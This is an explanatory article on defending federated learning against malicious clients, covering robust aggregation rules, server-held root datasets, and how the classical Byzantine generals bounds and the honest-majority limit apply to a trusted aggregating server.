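# Trusted Root Datasets and the Classical Byzantine Fault-Tolerance Bounds in Federated Learning

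## Federated learning, malicious clients and the root dataset

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their many owners. Each owner, such as a phone user or a hospital, trains a copy of the model locally and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them into a shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), by McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, introduced the name and the standard algorithm. Its motivating examples were the photos on a phone and the text its owner types, including passwords. Such data are good for training but too private to copy into a data centre without good reason.

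The participants are called clients. AEPD (2025), the Spanish data protection agency, distinguishes cross-device systems, in which a large number of phones or watches each hold one user's data, from cross-silo systems, in which a few banks or hospitals each hold a lot of data. Both usually have a central server, but clients can also exchange their models directly with each other. Whether there is a server matters once some clients are dishonest.

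### One round of training

A model, for this purpose, is a long list of numbers called parameters; call the list w. Training improves w in rounds, and Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, divide a round into three steps:

1. The server sends the current global model w to all n clients, or to a random subset of them.
2. Each client starts from w and trains on its own data for a while, ending at a local model $w_i$. It sends back its update, $g_i = w_i - w$.
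3. The server applies an aggregation rule, a function that turns the clients' updates into one global update g, and moves the model to w + αg, where α is a step size.

In federated averaging, or FedAvg, the aggregation rule is a weighted mean:

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{N}\, g_i$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the number of training examples client i holds, and N is the total over all clients. A client with 600 of 6,000 examples has a weight of one tenth. McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as a weighted average of the local models themselves, which is equivalent when α is 1.

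The data on one person's phone is a poor sample of the data on everyone's phones. Researchers call such data heterogeneous or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), and it causes even honest clients to send updates that disagree. Because the server sees none of the data, it has trouble telling an unusual client from a dishonest one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FL-OA*, count this problem among the main obstacles to any defence.

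### How one client moves the average

The FedAvg formula does not limit the size of an update. Suppose a model has a single parameter and is trained by ten clients with equal amounts of data. Nine are honest and send 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2, which add up to 9. The tenth is malicious and can set the average to any target T by sending 10T − 9. For a target of −5, it sends 10 × (−5) − 9 = −59, and the server computes (9 − 59)/10 = −5.

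The general proof takes one line, and Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues gave it in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). Let the server output any linear combination $\sum \lambda_i g_i$ with non-zero weights, and let client n want the output to be some vector U. It sends

$$g_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i g_i\Big)$$

and everything except U cancels. Choosing cleverer weights does not help. The server could set the attacker's weight to zero, but then it would already have to know who the attacker is.

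A forged update of −59 among values near 1 is easy to notice, and its size grows with the number of clients. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019) note in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* that this strategy works, but that a careful attacker would choose something less conspicuous. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) warn in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a few machines sending only moderate values can still cause a significant loss of performance.

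### Byzantine clients and their aims

A Byzantine client is one that may send the server anything. The term comes from a 1982 puzzle by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. The assumptions are deliberately harsh. In Chen, Su and Xu's *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), Byzantine machines have access to every data sample in the system, the server's program and its random choices. They can collude, and the attacker may control a different set of machines in each round. Few real attackers have this much information, but a guarantee against such a client also covers ordinary accidents, such as the miscalibrated scanners and mixed-up labels that *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) lists among the faults of hospital networks.

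Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is reliable, and Cao and colleagues assume that the attacker does not compromise it.

The number of malicious clients, f, matters as a share of the clients taking part in a given round, as *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses. That share can be quite different from the malicious share of the whole population. If 30% of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random, at least five of the ten will be malicious in about 15% of rounds. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* notes that when a robust rule weights clients by the size of their datasets, its breaking point depends on the malicious clients' share of the data rather than on their number.

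In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model wrong about nearly everything. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies this as an availability attack in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants wrong answers on only a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is a targeted attack that makes the model misbehave whenever an input carries a secret trigger, such as a small logo in the corner of an image, and work normally otherwise. The attacker can corrupt training data on the clients it controls, for instance by swapping labels, or write the malicious update directly. Cao and colleagues concentrate on the second method because any poisoned dataset yields an update that the attacker could have sent directly.

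According to NIST, untargeted attacks on federated learning usually require control of a large percentage of clients. Because they visibly reduce accuracy, they are also easier to notice than backdoors, which can leave accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The first well-known defences date from 2017 and 2018. Each replaces the mean with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot drag far.

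To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n values it has received for each parameter and takes the middle one. In the example with ten clients, the result is 0.95, and the −59 hardly affects it.

To compute the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the server drops the k largest and k smallest values of each parameter and averages the remaining n − 2k. Yin and colleagues analysed this rule together with the median. In the example, the trimmed mean with k = 1 is 0.975. For the protection to hold, k must be at least f, and it must also be less than n/2.

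Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, uses one client's whole update and discards the others. The server scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the one with the lowest score (1.0 in the example). The original guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) relaxed this to f < n/2 with a small change to the rule.

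These rules now serve more as baselines than as recommendations. Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages the several best-scoring updates, although the first proof that it is robust came only in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), by Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues. Krum depends on honest updates lying close together, but heterogeneous data spread them out. In the non-IID experiments of *SpectralKrum* (2025), Krum averaged only 26–28% accuracy across attacks, worse than the plain median. Attackers can also design updates against a particular rule. Cao and colleagues report that an attack built for Krum raised its error on a handwritten-digit benchmark from 0.10 to 0.90.

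All three rules require a majority of honest clients. If six of the ten clients in the example are malicious and each sends −5, the median is −5, and no permitted amount of trimming removes six values from one end. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) states that f < n/2 is necessary for any defence that relies on majority structure, because a malicious majority can "define the dominant behavior observed by the server".

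### What "tolerating" f clients means

A server that ignores every message and always outputs zero is immune to Byzantine clients but, as Yin and colleagues point out, learns nothing. A useful definition of tolerance must therefore include the quality of the result. The literature contains at least three such definitions, and much of the confusion about limits comes from switching between them.

Under the **bounded error** definition, a rule tolerates f malicious clients out of n if its output always stays within a finite distance of the honest clients' average. Bareilles and colleagues measure the squared distance relative to the spread of the honest updates, and take the worst case over everything the attacker might send. No rule can guarantee a ratio below f/(n − 2f). With 100 clients, this minimum is 0.125 when 10 are malicious, 2 when 40 are, and 24.5 when 49 are. At 50 the denominator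 is zero and no finite bound exists. A rule that tolerates 49 of 100 clients in this sense may therefore guarantee very little.

Yin and colleagues give a statistical version, for the final model instead of a single update. If each client holds m examples, then for a well-behaved class of problems (strongly convex ones, with a single bowl-shaped minimum) no algorithm can get its error below the order of

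$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\left(\frac{f}{n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

Recruiting more clients shrinks the second term. The first stays put as long as the malicious share stays the same.

**Convergence.** Blanchard and colleagues ask whether training still makes progress. They require, roughly, that the server's output point on average less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, which the server needs to reduce the model's error, and that it not vary too much. They prove that Krum meets this condition if honest clients draw their data from the same distribution and the noise in their gradients is small compared with the gradient itself. Chen and colleagues prove that their own rule, a geometric median of batch averages, brings the model to within a bounded error of the best model for any malicious share up to just under one half. The size of that error depends on f and on the amount of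 data.

**Unchanged test accuracy.** Cao and colleagues aim for a final model that is as accurate under attack as FedAvg is with no attack. This is the most useful of the three if it holds, and the hardest to establish, because an experiment covers only the attacks it includes. In *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), for example, plain FedAvg stayed near its clean accuracy until about 20% of the clients were malicious, and fell to 0.32 at 35%. A single malicious client can shift FedAvg's average by any amount, so accuracy held up only because the attack was much milder than the worst case. Test accuracy also does not reveal a backdoor, which needs a separate measurement.

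### The root dataset and the question of limits

A root dataset is a small, clean set of training examples that the server holds itself. Cao and colleagues, who introduced the term, suggest about 100 examples, few enough to collect and label by hand. They cite Google, which had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to produce such data for next-word prediction. In each round, the server trains on the root dataset exactly as a client would to compute its own update, then gives more weight to client updates that agree more closely with it.

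Sometimes the provider already has suitable data. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the provider trains a first version of an image model on clean data before any clients join, and keeps 1,000 of those images, 100 per class, as its root dataset. Other providers may have nothing suitable. Zhang and colleagues consider a root dataset difficult to build in practice, since privacy rules are often the reason for using federated learning, and they propose that a third party hold it instead.

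The root dataset provides a root of trust, something that the system assumes to be honest and uses to judge everything else. The median relies instead on the assumption that most clients are honest. Zhang and colleagues sort existing defences into those that need an honest majority and those that need a root dataset, and say that the second group requires no assumption about the proportion of honest clients. Cao and colleagues report accurate models when 60% of clients are malicious, and *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a server-held "trust set" at the same proportion.

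Such results seem to conflict with two older limits. Under the 1982 Byzantine generals bound, n participants who exchange unsigned messages, f of them malicious, can guarantee agreement only if n is at least 3f + 1, which means more than two thirds must be honest. Under the one-half limit, a server with no outside information cannot guarantee a good aggregate once f reaches n/2. With 100 participants, the first limit allows at most 33 malicious participants and the second at most 49, so 60 would exceed both.

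One question is which of the two limits applies to a federated server, given that its clients report to it and need not agree among themselves. Another is whether a root dataset removes that limit, moves it, or supplies outside information that the limit assumes is unavailable. Any answer has to account for the root-only baseline, which is the model a server with clean data could train on the root dataset alone, ignoring every client. Malicious clients could not affect that model, even if every client were malicious.

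## What the Byzantine generals results prove

The Byzantine generals problem grew out of the design of SIFT, a fault-tolerant aircraft computer that engineers at SRI International in California were developing in the late 1970s. Its processors had to agree on the time, sensor readings and the results of diagnostic tests. The engineers at first assumed that simple majority votes would be enough. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) explained that they are not, because a faulty processor can send different values to two other processors, which then compute different averages.

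Two years later, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) retold the problem as a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Lamport recalls that a puzzle about dining philosophers had attracted a lot of attention, and he wanted the same for this problem.

### The problem and its conditions

Several divisions of an army are camped around an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and f of the n generals are traitors. Lamport and colleagues want a procedure that guarantees two things:

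- **Condition A.** All loyal generals decide on the same plan.
- **Condition B.** A small number of traitors cannot make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan.

In "The Byzantine Generals Problem", each general reports an observation, such as "attack" or "retreat", and everyone applies the same rule to the same list of n reports. Condition A then holds. For condition B, the paper suggests a robust rule such as a majority vote. A few traitors can swing a vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and in that case, the paper argues, neither decision could be called bad.

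The hard part is getting the same list to every loyal general. A traitor can equivocate, which means sending different messages to different receivers while claiming to send the same one. Since the list consists of n separate reports, Lamport and colleagues study one report at a time. They call its sender the commander and the other n − 1 generals lieutenants, and they require two "interactive consistency" conditions:

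- **IC1.** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2.** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the commander's order.

IC1 follows from IC2 when the commander is loyal, so it adds a requirement only when the commander is a traitor. The generals build the full list by running the procedure n times, once with each general as commander.

Three assumptions describe the messengers:

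- **A1.** Every message arrives as the sender wrote it.
- **A2.** The receiver knows who sent it.
- **A3.** The receiver can detect that a message is missing.

Lamport and colleagues call such messages oral, because the sender completely controls their contents. Under A2, no traitor can impersonate another general on a direct line. But when one lieutenant tells another what the commander ordered, the listener cannot check the claim.

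A3 is a stronger assumption than it looks, because a processor can detect a missing message only if there is a known limit on how long a message can take and the processor's clock roughly matches the sender's.

### Three generals and one traitor

With three generals and oral messages, no procedure works if even one general is a traitor. The proof compares three situations that differ in who the traitor is.

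| Traitor | What Lieutenant 1 receives | What Lieutenant 2 receives | What the conditions require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | "attack" from the commander; "the order was retreat" from Lieutenant 2 | (traitor) | Lieutenant 1 attacks, by IC2 |
| The commander | "attack" from the commander; "the order was retreat" from Lieutenant 2 | "retreat" from the commander; "the order was attack" from Lieutenant 1 | Both do the same thing, by IC1 |
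| Lieutenant 1 | (traitor) | "retreat" from the commander; "the order was attack" from Lieutenant 1 | Lieutenant 2 retreats, by IC2 |

Suppose first that Lieutenant 2 is the traitor. The loyal commander orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must still attack, because IC2 requires loyal lieutenants to obey a loyal commander.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports an order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so under any fixed procedure he must attack again.

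The same reasoning applies to Lieutenant 2. If Lieutenant 1 were the traitor and the loyal commander had ordered a retreat, Lieutenant 2 would have to retreat. Lieutenant 2 receives the same messages here, where the commander is the traitor, so Lieutenant 2 retreats while Lieutenant 1 attacks, and IC1 fails.

The contradiction arises only if any of the three participants could be the traitor. Each lieutenant must allow that the other is a traitor, and the clash occurs when the commander is the traitor. If everyone knew the commander to be loyal, the middle row of the table would disappear, and the lieutenants could obey the order they received. A participant whose loyalty is common knowledge therefore removes a step the proof depends on, which is why a trusted server changes the question.

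More rounds of messages do not help the lieutenants. Lamport and colleagues tell readers to be "very suspicious" of informal arguments like the one above, since they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results, and they refer to the 1980 paper for a rigorous version. There, Pease and colleagues consider processors A, B and C and allow any protocol, even one with infinitely many rounds. They construct C's lies so that A receives the same messages, including every report of a report, as if C honestly held the value 1 and B were faulty. B receives the same messages as if C honestly held 2 and A were faulty. A must therefore record 1 for C, and B must record 2.

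### From three generals to any number

Lamport and colleagues extend the result by simulation. Suppose someone has a procedure that lets six generals cope with two traitors. To keep the two groups apart, the paper calls these six the Albanian generals. Three Byzantine generals could then use the procedure as follows:

1. Each Byzantine general acts out two Albanians. The Byzantine commander plays the Albanian commander and one Albanian lieutenant, and each Byzantine lieutenant plays two Albanian lieutenants.
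2. If one Byzantine general is a traitor, at most two Albanians misbehave. By assumption the procedure can cope with that.
3. All the loyal Albanian lieutenants therefore obey the same order, and each loyal Byzantine lieutenant does whatever his Albanians do.

The three Byzantine generals would now have a way to cope with one traitor, which is impossible. So the six-general procedure cannot exist.

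The argument for six generals extends to any group of at least three and at most 3f generals. Such a group splits into three parts of at most f each, and one treacherous Byzantine general controls only one part. A group of n generals therefore needs n ≥ 3f + 1 to cope with f traitors. For example, a group of 100 cannot cope with 34 traitors, because it splits into parts of 34, 33 and 33.

Weakening IC1 and IC2 does little to avoid the bound. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) covers every problem in which honest participants must settle on one common value, whatever the rule for which values are acceptable. It shows that without signatures, and with n at most 3f, such a problem is solvable only if some fixed answer is acceptable regardless of the inputs. The participants could then decide on that answer without exchanging a message, much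 like the server that always outputs zero.

### Four generals with unsigned messages

Four generals can tolerate one traitor among them by using the oral-message algorithm. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants, and each lieutenant reports the order he received to the other two. Each lieutenant then takes the majority of the commander's order and the two reports. A missing message counts as "retreat", which is also the default if there is no majority.

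The commander orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 is a traitor and tells the other two lieutenants that the order was to retreat. Lieutenants 1 and 2 each receive "attack" from the commander and from each other, and "retreat" from Lieutenant 3. Both follow the two-to-one majority and attack, so IC2 holds.

If the commander is a traitor, he might tell Lieutenants 1 and 3 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. All three lieutenants are loyal and truthfully tell each other what order they received, so each counts two votes for attack and one for retreat, and all three attack. If the commander had sent three different attack times, no order would have had a majority, and all three would have retreated by default. Both outcomes satisfy IC1, which requires only that the loyal lieutenants act together, even if they never learn what the commander wanted.

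With only three generals, each lieutenant has one value from the commander and one report. If they conflict, there is no majority.

With more traitors, the lieutenants' reports also need protection, because several liars can tell different lieutenants different things about what they heard. The general algorithm therefore works recursively, with each lieutenant sending his report as if he were the commander in a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose there are seven generals, two of them traitors. If the commander is a traitor, only one of the six lieutenants is too. The smaller algorithm tolerates that, so all loyal lieutenants receive the same list of reports. If the commander is loyal, at least four of the six lieutenants are loyal, and Lamport and colleagues prove that their reports still arrive correctly and form a majority.

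The recursive algorithm can take up to (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages to tolerate f traitors among n generals, according to the 1982 paper. That is 120 messages for seven generals with two traitors, and more than 10^65 for 100 generals with 33. Dolev and Strong, in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, found algorithms in which the number of messages grows only polynomially, with and without signatures. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds. Neither result changes the 3f + 1 bound, which applies however many messages or rounds an algorithm uses.

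### Signed messages

The impossibility proof relies on a lieutenant's power to misreport an order. Lamport and colleagues remove that power with a further assumption:

- **A4.** Nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message without detection, and anyone can check a signature.

They assume nothing about the traitors' signatures. Traitors may sign for one another, so they can still collude.

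With A4, three generals can cope with one traitor. The commander signs an order and sends it to both lieutenants. Each lieutenant forwards it to the other, keeps a set of the properly signed orders received, and applies a fixed rule to that set. The rule chooses the order if there is only one, and "retreat" if there is none. If there are two or more, the rule can choose in any way, such as taking the median, as long as every lieutenant uses the same rule.

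Suppose the commander is the traitor and signs "attack" for Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" for Lieutenant 2. After forwarding, both lieutenants hold the set {attack, retreat}, so they make the same choice. They also know that the commander is a traitor, because his signature is on two different orders. Now suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, while Lieutenant 2 is the traitor. Lieutenant 2 cannot produce a signed order to retreat. The worst he can do is stay silent, and Lieutenant 1 still attacks. Signatures therefore rule out the rows with a lying lieutenant in the table of three situations.

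For larger groups, each lieutenant who receives a new order signs it and passes it on. Traitors could still hold back a second signed order and show it to one loyal lieutenant when it is too late to forward it. The algorithm prevents this by requiring more signatures in later rounds. An order that arrives in the last round, round f + 1, counts only if f lieutenants have signed it after the commander. Two different signed orders can exist only if the commander is one of the f traitors, which leaves at most f − 1 traitors among the lieutenants. At least one of the f signers is therefore loyal and has already sent the order to everyone else.

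This argument works for any number of traitors f, even if they outnumber the loyal generals, though the problem is vacuous unless at least two generals are loyal. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) gives the modern form of the result, due to Dolev and Strong in 1983. With signatures, a sender can broadcast to n parties despite any f < n malicious ones, in f + 1 rounds and with message volume on the order of n²f. For example, if 60 of 100 participants are malicious, the 40 honest ones can still agree on what any given participant said.

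Roughgarden, in lecture notes on the foundations of blockchains, explains why the impossibility argument fails when messages are signed. His version of the proof requires a traitor to imitate four nodes of an imaginary six-node ring, but the traitor cannot produce those nodes' signed messages.

Signatures help this much only when messages arrive on time. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1984) covers networks where the limit on message delay is unknown, or where a limit holds only after some unknown time. Agreement in these networks requires n > 3f, with or without signatures. A general who has not heard from a colleague cannot tell whether the colleague is a silent traitor or the messenger is slow, and a signature cannot help until the message carrying it arrives.

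The layout of the network also matters. In both algorithms, every general can write directly to every other. If some pairs can communicate only through intermediaries, traitors in between can cut them off. Vaidya and Tseng (2026), in *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs with Message Authentication*, state that a network with two-way links must stay connected after the removal of any 2f participants if messages are unsigned, or any f if they are signed.

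### Approximate agreement is no easier

Lamport and colleagues showed that the bound applies to approximate agreement as well as to sharp choices such as attack or retreat. Approximate agreement is enough for model updates, which are lists of real numbers, because small differences between them do little harm.

They let the commander order a time of attack and relax both conditions. Loyal lieutenants must attack within 10 minutes of one another, and if the commander is loyal, within 10 minutes of the time ordered. Suppose three generals had a procedure that achieved this despite one traitor. They could then use it to agree exactly on whether to attack. The commander would send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat", and each lieutenant would act on the time the procedure gave him:

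- If the time is 1:10 or earlier, attack.
- If it is 1:50 or later, retreat.
- If it is in between, ask the other lieutenant. If the other has already decided, do the same; if not, retreat.

If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant gets a time within 10 minutes of 1:00 or 2:00 and immediately makes the correct decision. If the commander is a traitor, both lieutenants are loyal and their times differ by at most 10 minutes, so one cannot have 1:10 or earlier while the other has 1:50 or later. Either both immediately make the same decision, or at least one asks the other and they reach the same decision. The procedure would therefore solve the exact problem for three generals and one traitor, which is impossible. The approximate procedure is therefore impossible too, and the simulation argument extends this result to all n ≤ 3f.

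The 10 minutes are arbitrary, since a looser tolerance only requires the commander to choose times further apart. But the proof concerns several lieutenants who must reach nearly the same value even when a traitor sends conflicting values to different generals. It does not apply to a single recipient who averages a list of numbers, because that recipient has nobody to agree with.

### Agreeing on one order and deciding on everyone's inputs

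The signed-message algorithm shows that signatures can make a malicious majority harmless, but only for broadcast, in which one participant sends a value and the others must agree on what it was. Federated learning resembles consensus, in which every participant starts with an input and the group must settle on one output that reflects the honest inputs.

A common minimum requirement for consensus is strong validity, which means that if all honest participants have the same input, the output must be that input. *Brief Announcement* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2022) states that, with unforgeable signatures, such consensus is possible in a synchronous network if and only if n > 2f. Civit and colleagues give a short proof that it is impossible when n ≤ 2f.

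Take four generals, two of whom may be traitors. Generals 1 and 2 have the input "attack", and Generals 3 and 4 have the input "retreat". All four follow the procedure perfectly and sign everything. The resulting messages fit two opposite stories:

- Generals 1 and 2 are loyal. Generals 3 and 4 are traitors who behave like loyal generals with the input "retreat". The output must be "attack".
- Generals 3 and 4 are loyal, and Generals 1 and 2 are the impostors. The output must be "retreat".

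No procedure can give both outputs for the same messages. Signatures cannot help, because the traitors have lied only about their own inputs, and a signature proves who made a statement, not whether it is true. The same holds for any n ≤ 2f.

When fewer than half of the participants are malicious, broadcast can be used to reach consensus. Katz describes the construction in lecture notes from the University of Maryland. Each participant broadcasts an input, and everyone takes the majority of the n results. When half or more are malicious, broadcast still works, but the majority vote is no longer reliable. If 60 of 100 participants are malicious, signatures can still give all 40 honest ones the same list of 100 inputs, but the attacker wrote 60 of them and so controls the result of the vote.

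The two classical limits therefore have different causes. The 3f + 1 bound comes from equivocation and unverifiable relaying, and signatures remove it when messages arrive on time. The requirement of an honest majority comes from false inputs, which are just as effective when everyone receives the same copy. For example, the six malicious clients shifted the median without equivocating, by each sending −5 to the server.

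Papers that report different limits for signed messages often differ only in what they require of the output. Dwork and colleagues distinguish strong unanimity, in which a unanimous input must always prevail, from weak unanimity, in which it must prevail only if no participant is faulty. Weak unanimity is achievable with signatures for any number of traitors, but it is of little use against an attacker, because a single faulty participant, even one that does nothing visible, removes the requirement that a unanimous input prevail.

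Strong validity applies only when all honest inputs are identical, and the updates of honest federated clients almost never are. In the earlier example with ten clients, the nine honest ones sent values between 0.8 and 1.2, so strong validity would have permitted any output, including −59. For numerical inputs, Vaidya and Tseng describe a more suitable requirement, that the output must lie within the range of the honest inputs, which in the example is between 0.8 and 1.2. The coordinate-wise median meets this requirement for each parameter as long as f < n/2. No rule can meet it when f = n/2, for the reason given in the story of the impostors.

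Blockchains have the same difficulty, since honest participants rarely propose identical blocks of transactions. Civit and colleagues explain that blockchain protocols therefore rely on external validity, the requirement that the chosen value pass a test anyone can carry out. For example, a transaction must carry the correct signature of the client who issued it. The result depends only on the value, not on how many participants support it. A server's root dataset serves a similar purpose for model updates, but agreement with about 100 examples is a much looser test than a valid signature, because a harmful update may pass and an honest update from an unusual client may fail.

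### The undefined "bad plan"

Condition B, that a few traitors must not cause a bad plan, is the part of the generals problem closest to the concerns of federated learning, but Lamport and colleagues leave it informal. They write that the condition is hard to formalise because it would require saying precisely what a bad plan is, and that "we do not attempt to do so". Their proofs concern only IC1 and IC2. To get from a consistent list of reports to a good decision, they rely on the robust rule that the generals apply to the list, and on the remark that a few traitors can sway a majority vote only when the vote was close.

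That remark makes sense for a choice between two options when most generals are loyal, but it does not apply to a model with millions of parameters, where a small shift in a particular direction can install a backdoor. The bounded-error and convergence definitions of tolerance can be read as later attempts to state condition B precisely for machine learning. The 3f + 1 theorem neither implies nor contradicts these definitions.

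The 1982 paper acknowledges this limit in its discussion of real computers, where the commander is an input device, such as a radar, and the lieutenants are the processors that use its readings. Connecting all the processors to the same wire does not ensure that they read the same value, because a faulty device can send a marginal signal that some processors read as 0 and others as 1. The processors still have to exchange the values they received. But a broken radar may also send every processor the same meaningless value. Lamport and colleagues write that a solution to the generals problem can then only "guarantee that all processors use the same input value", even though that value is meaningless.

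"The Byzantine Generals Problem" recommends using several devices for important inputs, such as separate radars in a missile defence system. The processors would first agree on each radar's reading and then combine the readings. If most of the radars are broken in the same way, or an enemy controls them, the processors will agree on a false picture of the sky. To notice the error, they would need information about the sky that did not come from those radars.

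## The view that the generals' bound does not govern a server that aggregates alone

According to one view, a method that survives 60 malicious clients out of 100 does not conflict with the generals' bound, because the two concern different problems. The 3f + 1 bound applies to participants who must agree with one another and cannot be certain that any other participant is honest. A federated server aggregates alone. It collects n updates, computes one result and sends it out, and nearly everyone who analyses such systems assumes that it is honest. If it is, the generals' bound does not apply, even without a root dataset.

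This view is right, and the proof is short, but an honest server without outside information still faces the one-half limit, which has its own proof.

### A general whom everyone knows to be loyal

Suppose that there are n generals, f of them traitors, and that everyone knows General 1 to be loyal. Unsigned messages are then enough for agreement:

1. Every other general sends an observation to General 1.
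2. General 1 applies a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, to the n observations and announces the result. The loyal generals carry it out.

For any f, all loyal generals follow the same plan, because General 1 tells everyone the same thing. A traitor can lie to General 1 but cannot tell different generals different things, because only General 1 is listening. Misreporting General 1's announcement also has no effect, because each general hears it directly and ignores what the others say about it. With 100 generals, the procedure takes 99 messages to General 1 and 99 back, far fewer than the 1982 recursive algorithm can require.

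The impossibility proof for three generals needs a case in which the commander is a traitor, so it fails when the commander is known to be loyal. The extension to larger groups, in which three generals each simulate about a third of a larger army, also fails. If everyone knows that one member of the army is loyal, the general who simulates that member must be loyal too. The argument then reaches no contradiction, because it shows only that three generals can cope with a traitor if one of them is known to be loyal, which is true.

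Some of the 1982 conditions still matter. The server must know which client sent each update and notice when one is missing. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, assume a known limit on delays, so a client that sends nothing must be faulty, and the server removes it and lowers n and f. In Chen and colleagues' method, the server replaces the missing update with an arbitrary value and relies on the aggregation rule to tolerate it.

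### Why the server's honesty matters more than the network

In the discussion at the end of "FLTrust", Cao and colleagues write that clients in conventional fault-tolerant computing communicate with each other to compute results, while clients in federated learning communicate only with a cloud server. They add that FLTrust takes advantage of this difference, since a central server can collect a root dataset and use it to guide the aggregation.

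The conclusion is correct because "FLTrust" assumes that the attacker does not compromise the server. The pattern of communication alone would not remove the bound. A network in which everyone talks only to a hub is about the worst possible for the generals, because agreement with unsigned messages requires a network that stays connected after the loss of any 2f participants, and losing the hub alone disconnects everyone else.

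FedAvg, the median and Krum also rely on that assumption. It therefore explains why the 3f + 1 bound is irrelevant to all of them, but not why FLTrust should survive a malicious majority when the median does not.

Liu and colleagues isolate the effect of the server by considering the same algorithms with and without a trustworthy one. With the server, they assume only that f < n/2. In a peer-to-peer network, where every client can write to every other, the clients can simulate the server by using Byzantine broadcast to give everyone the same inputs, provided that f < n/3. With 100 clients, f can therefore be at most 49 with the server and 33 without it. The optimisation problem is the same, so the stricter condition comes entirely from replacing the server. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Peer-to-Peer Distributed Gradient-Descent* (2021) also gives the lack of a trustworthy server as the reason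 the peer-to-peer problem is harder.

Chen and colleagues note that "the server" is often several machines in practice. If an attacker could take over some of them, the machines would have to agree among themselves, and the generals' bound would apply to the number of servers, regardless of the number of clients.

### Ten clients and two possible worlds

An honest server satisfies what Lamport and colleagues called condition A, which is agreement, but not condition B, that the traitors must not bring about a bad plan. The exchange that defeated four generals when two of them might be traitors works just as well against a server without outside information. A numerical example shows how large the error can be.

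Ten clients each report a number that summarises their data, and the server wants the average over the honest clients. Clients 1 to 5 report values centred on 0, and clients 6 to 10 report values centred on 10. The server knows that exactly five clients are malicious. Two worlds fit what it sees:

| | Clients 1 to 5 | Clients 6 to 10 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Honest, with data centred on 0 | Malicious, inventing data centred on 10 | 0 |
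| World 2 | Malicious, inventing data centred on 0 | Honest, with data centred on 10 | 10 |

The reports are identical in both worlds, so any fixed rule gives the same output x in both. Its error is |x| in World 1 and |10 − x| in World 2. These add up to at least 10, so the rule is off by 5 or more in at least one world. Answering 5 keeps the larger error as small as possible, but is wrong in both worlds. If the malicious clients had invented data centred on a million, the unavoidable error would have been 500,000. Since the attacker can choose the gap, no rule can guarantee a finite limit on the error. Liu and colleagues state in a lemma that when f ≥ n/2, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an answer within a distance ε of the right one, however large ε is.

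Randomizing the server's algorithm does not solve the problem, because each output still has the same probability in both worlds, so the expected errors still add up to at least 10. Further rounds of training do not help either, because the malicious clients can follow the training procedure faithfully on their invented data and answer every request exactly as honest clients would in the other world.

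The difficulty remains even when the server sees more than updates. In a closely related proof, Liu and colleagues let the server see each client's entire cost function, which measures how poorly every possible model fits that client's data. The server still cannot tell which of two groups of clients is honest. The same would be true if clients sent their full datasets, as long as the malicious ones could fabricate theirs.

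With more than five malicious clients, the attacker has more than it needs. If six of the ten are malicious, for example, clients 1 to 4 can report 0, clients 7 to 10 can report 10, and the remaining two can report anything, so either group of four could be the honest one.

With four malicious clients, the argument fails. Suppose six clients report 0 and four report 10. If all honest clients have similar data, the six must be the honest ones, because otherwise six clients would be malicious. The server can conclude this only because it knows that f is at most 4, which it could not have learned from the updates.

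### What a signature proves about an update

Signatures allow the generals to cope with any number of traitors, but they don't show a server which updates are false. A signature identifies only the sender, and a malicious client can sign its own false update. All ten clients can therefore sign their reports in both worlds, and every signature will be valid.

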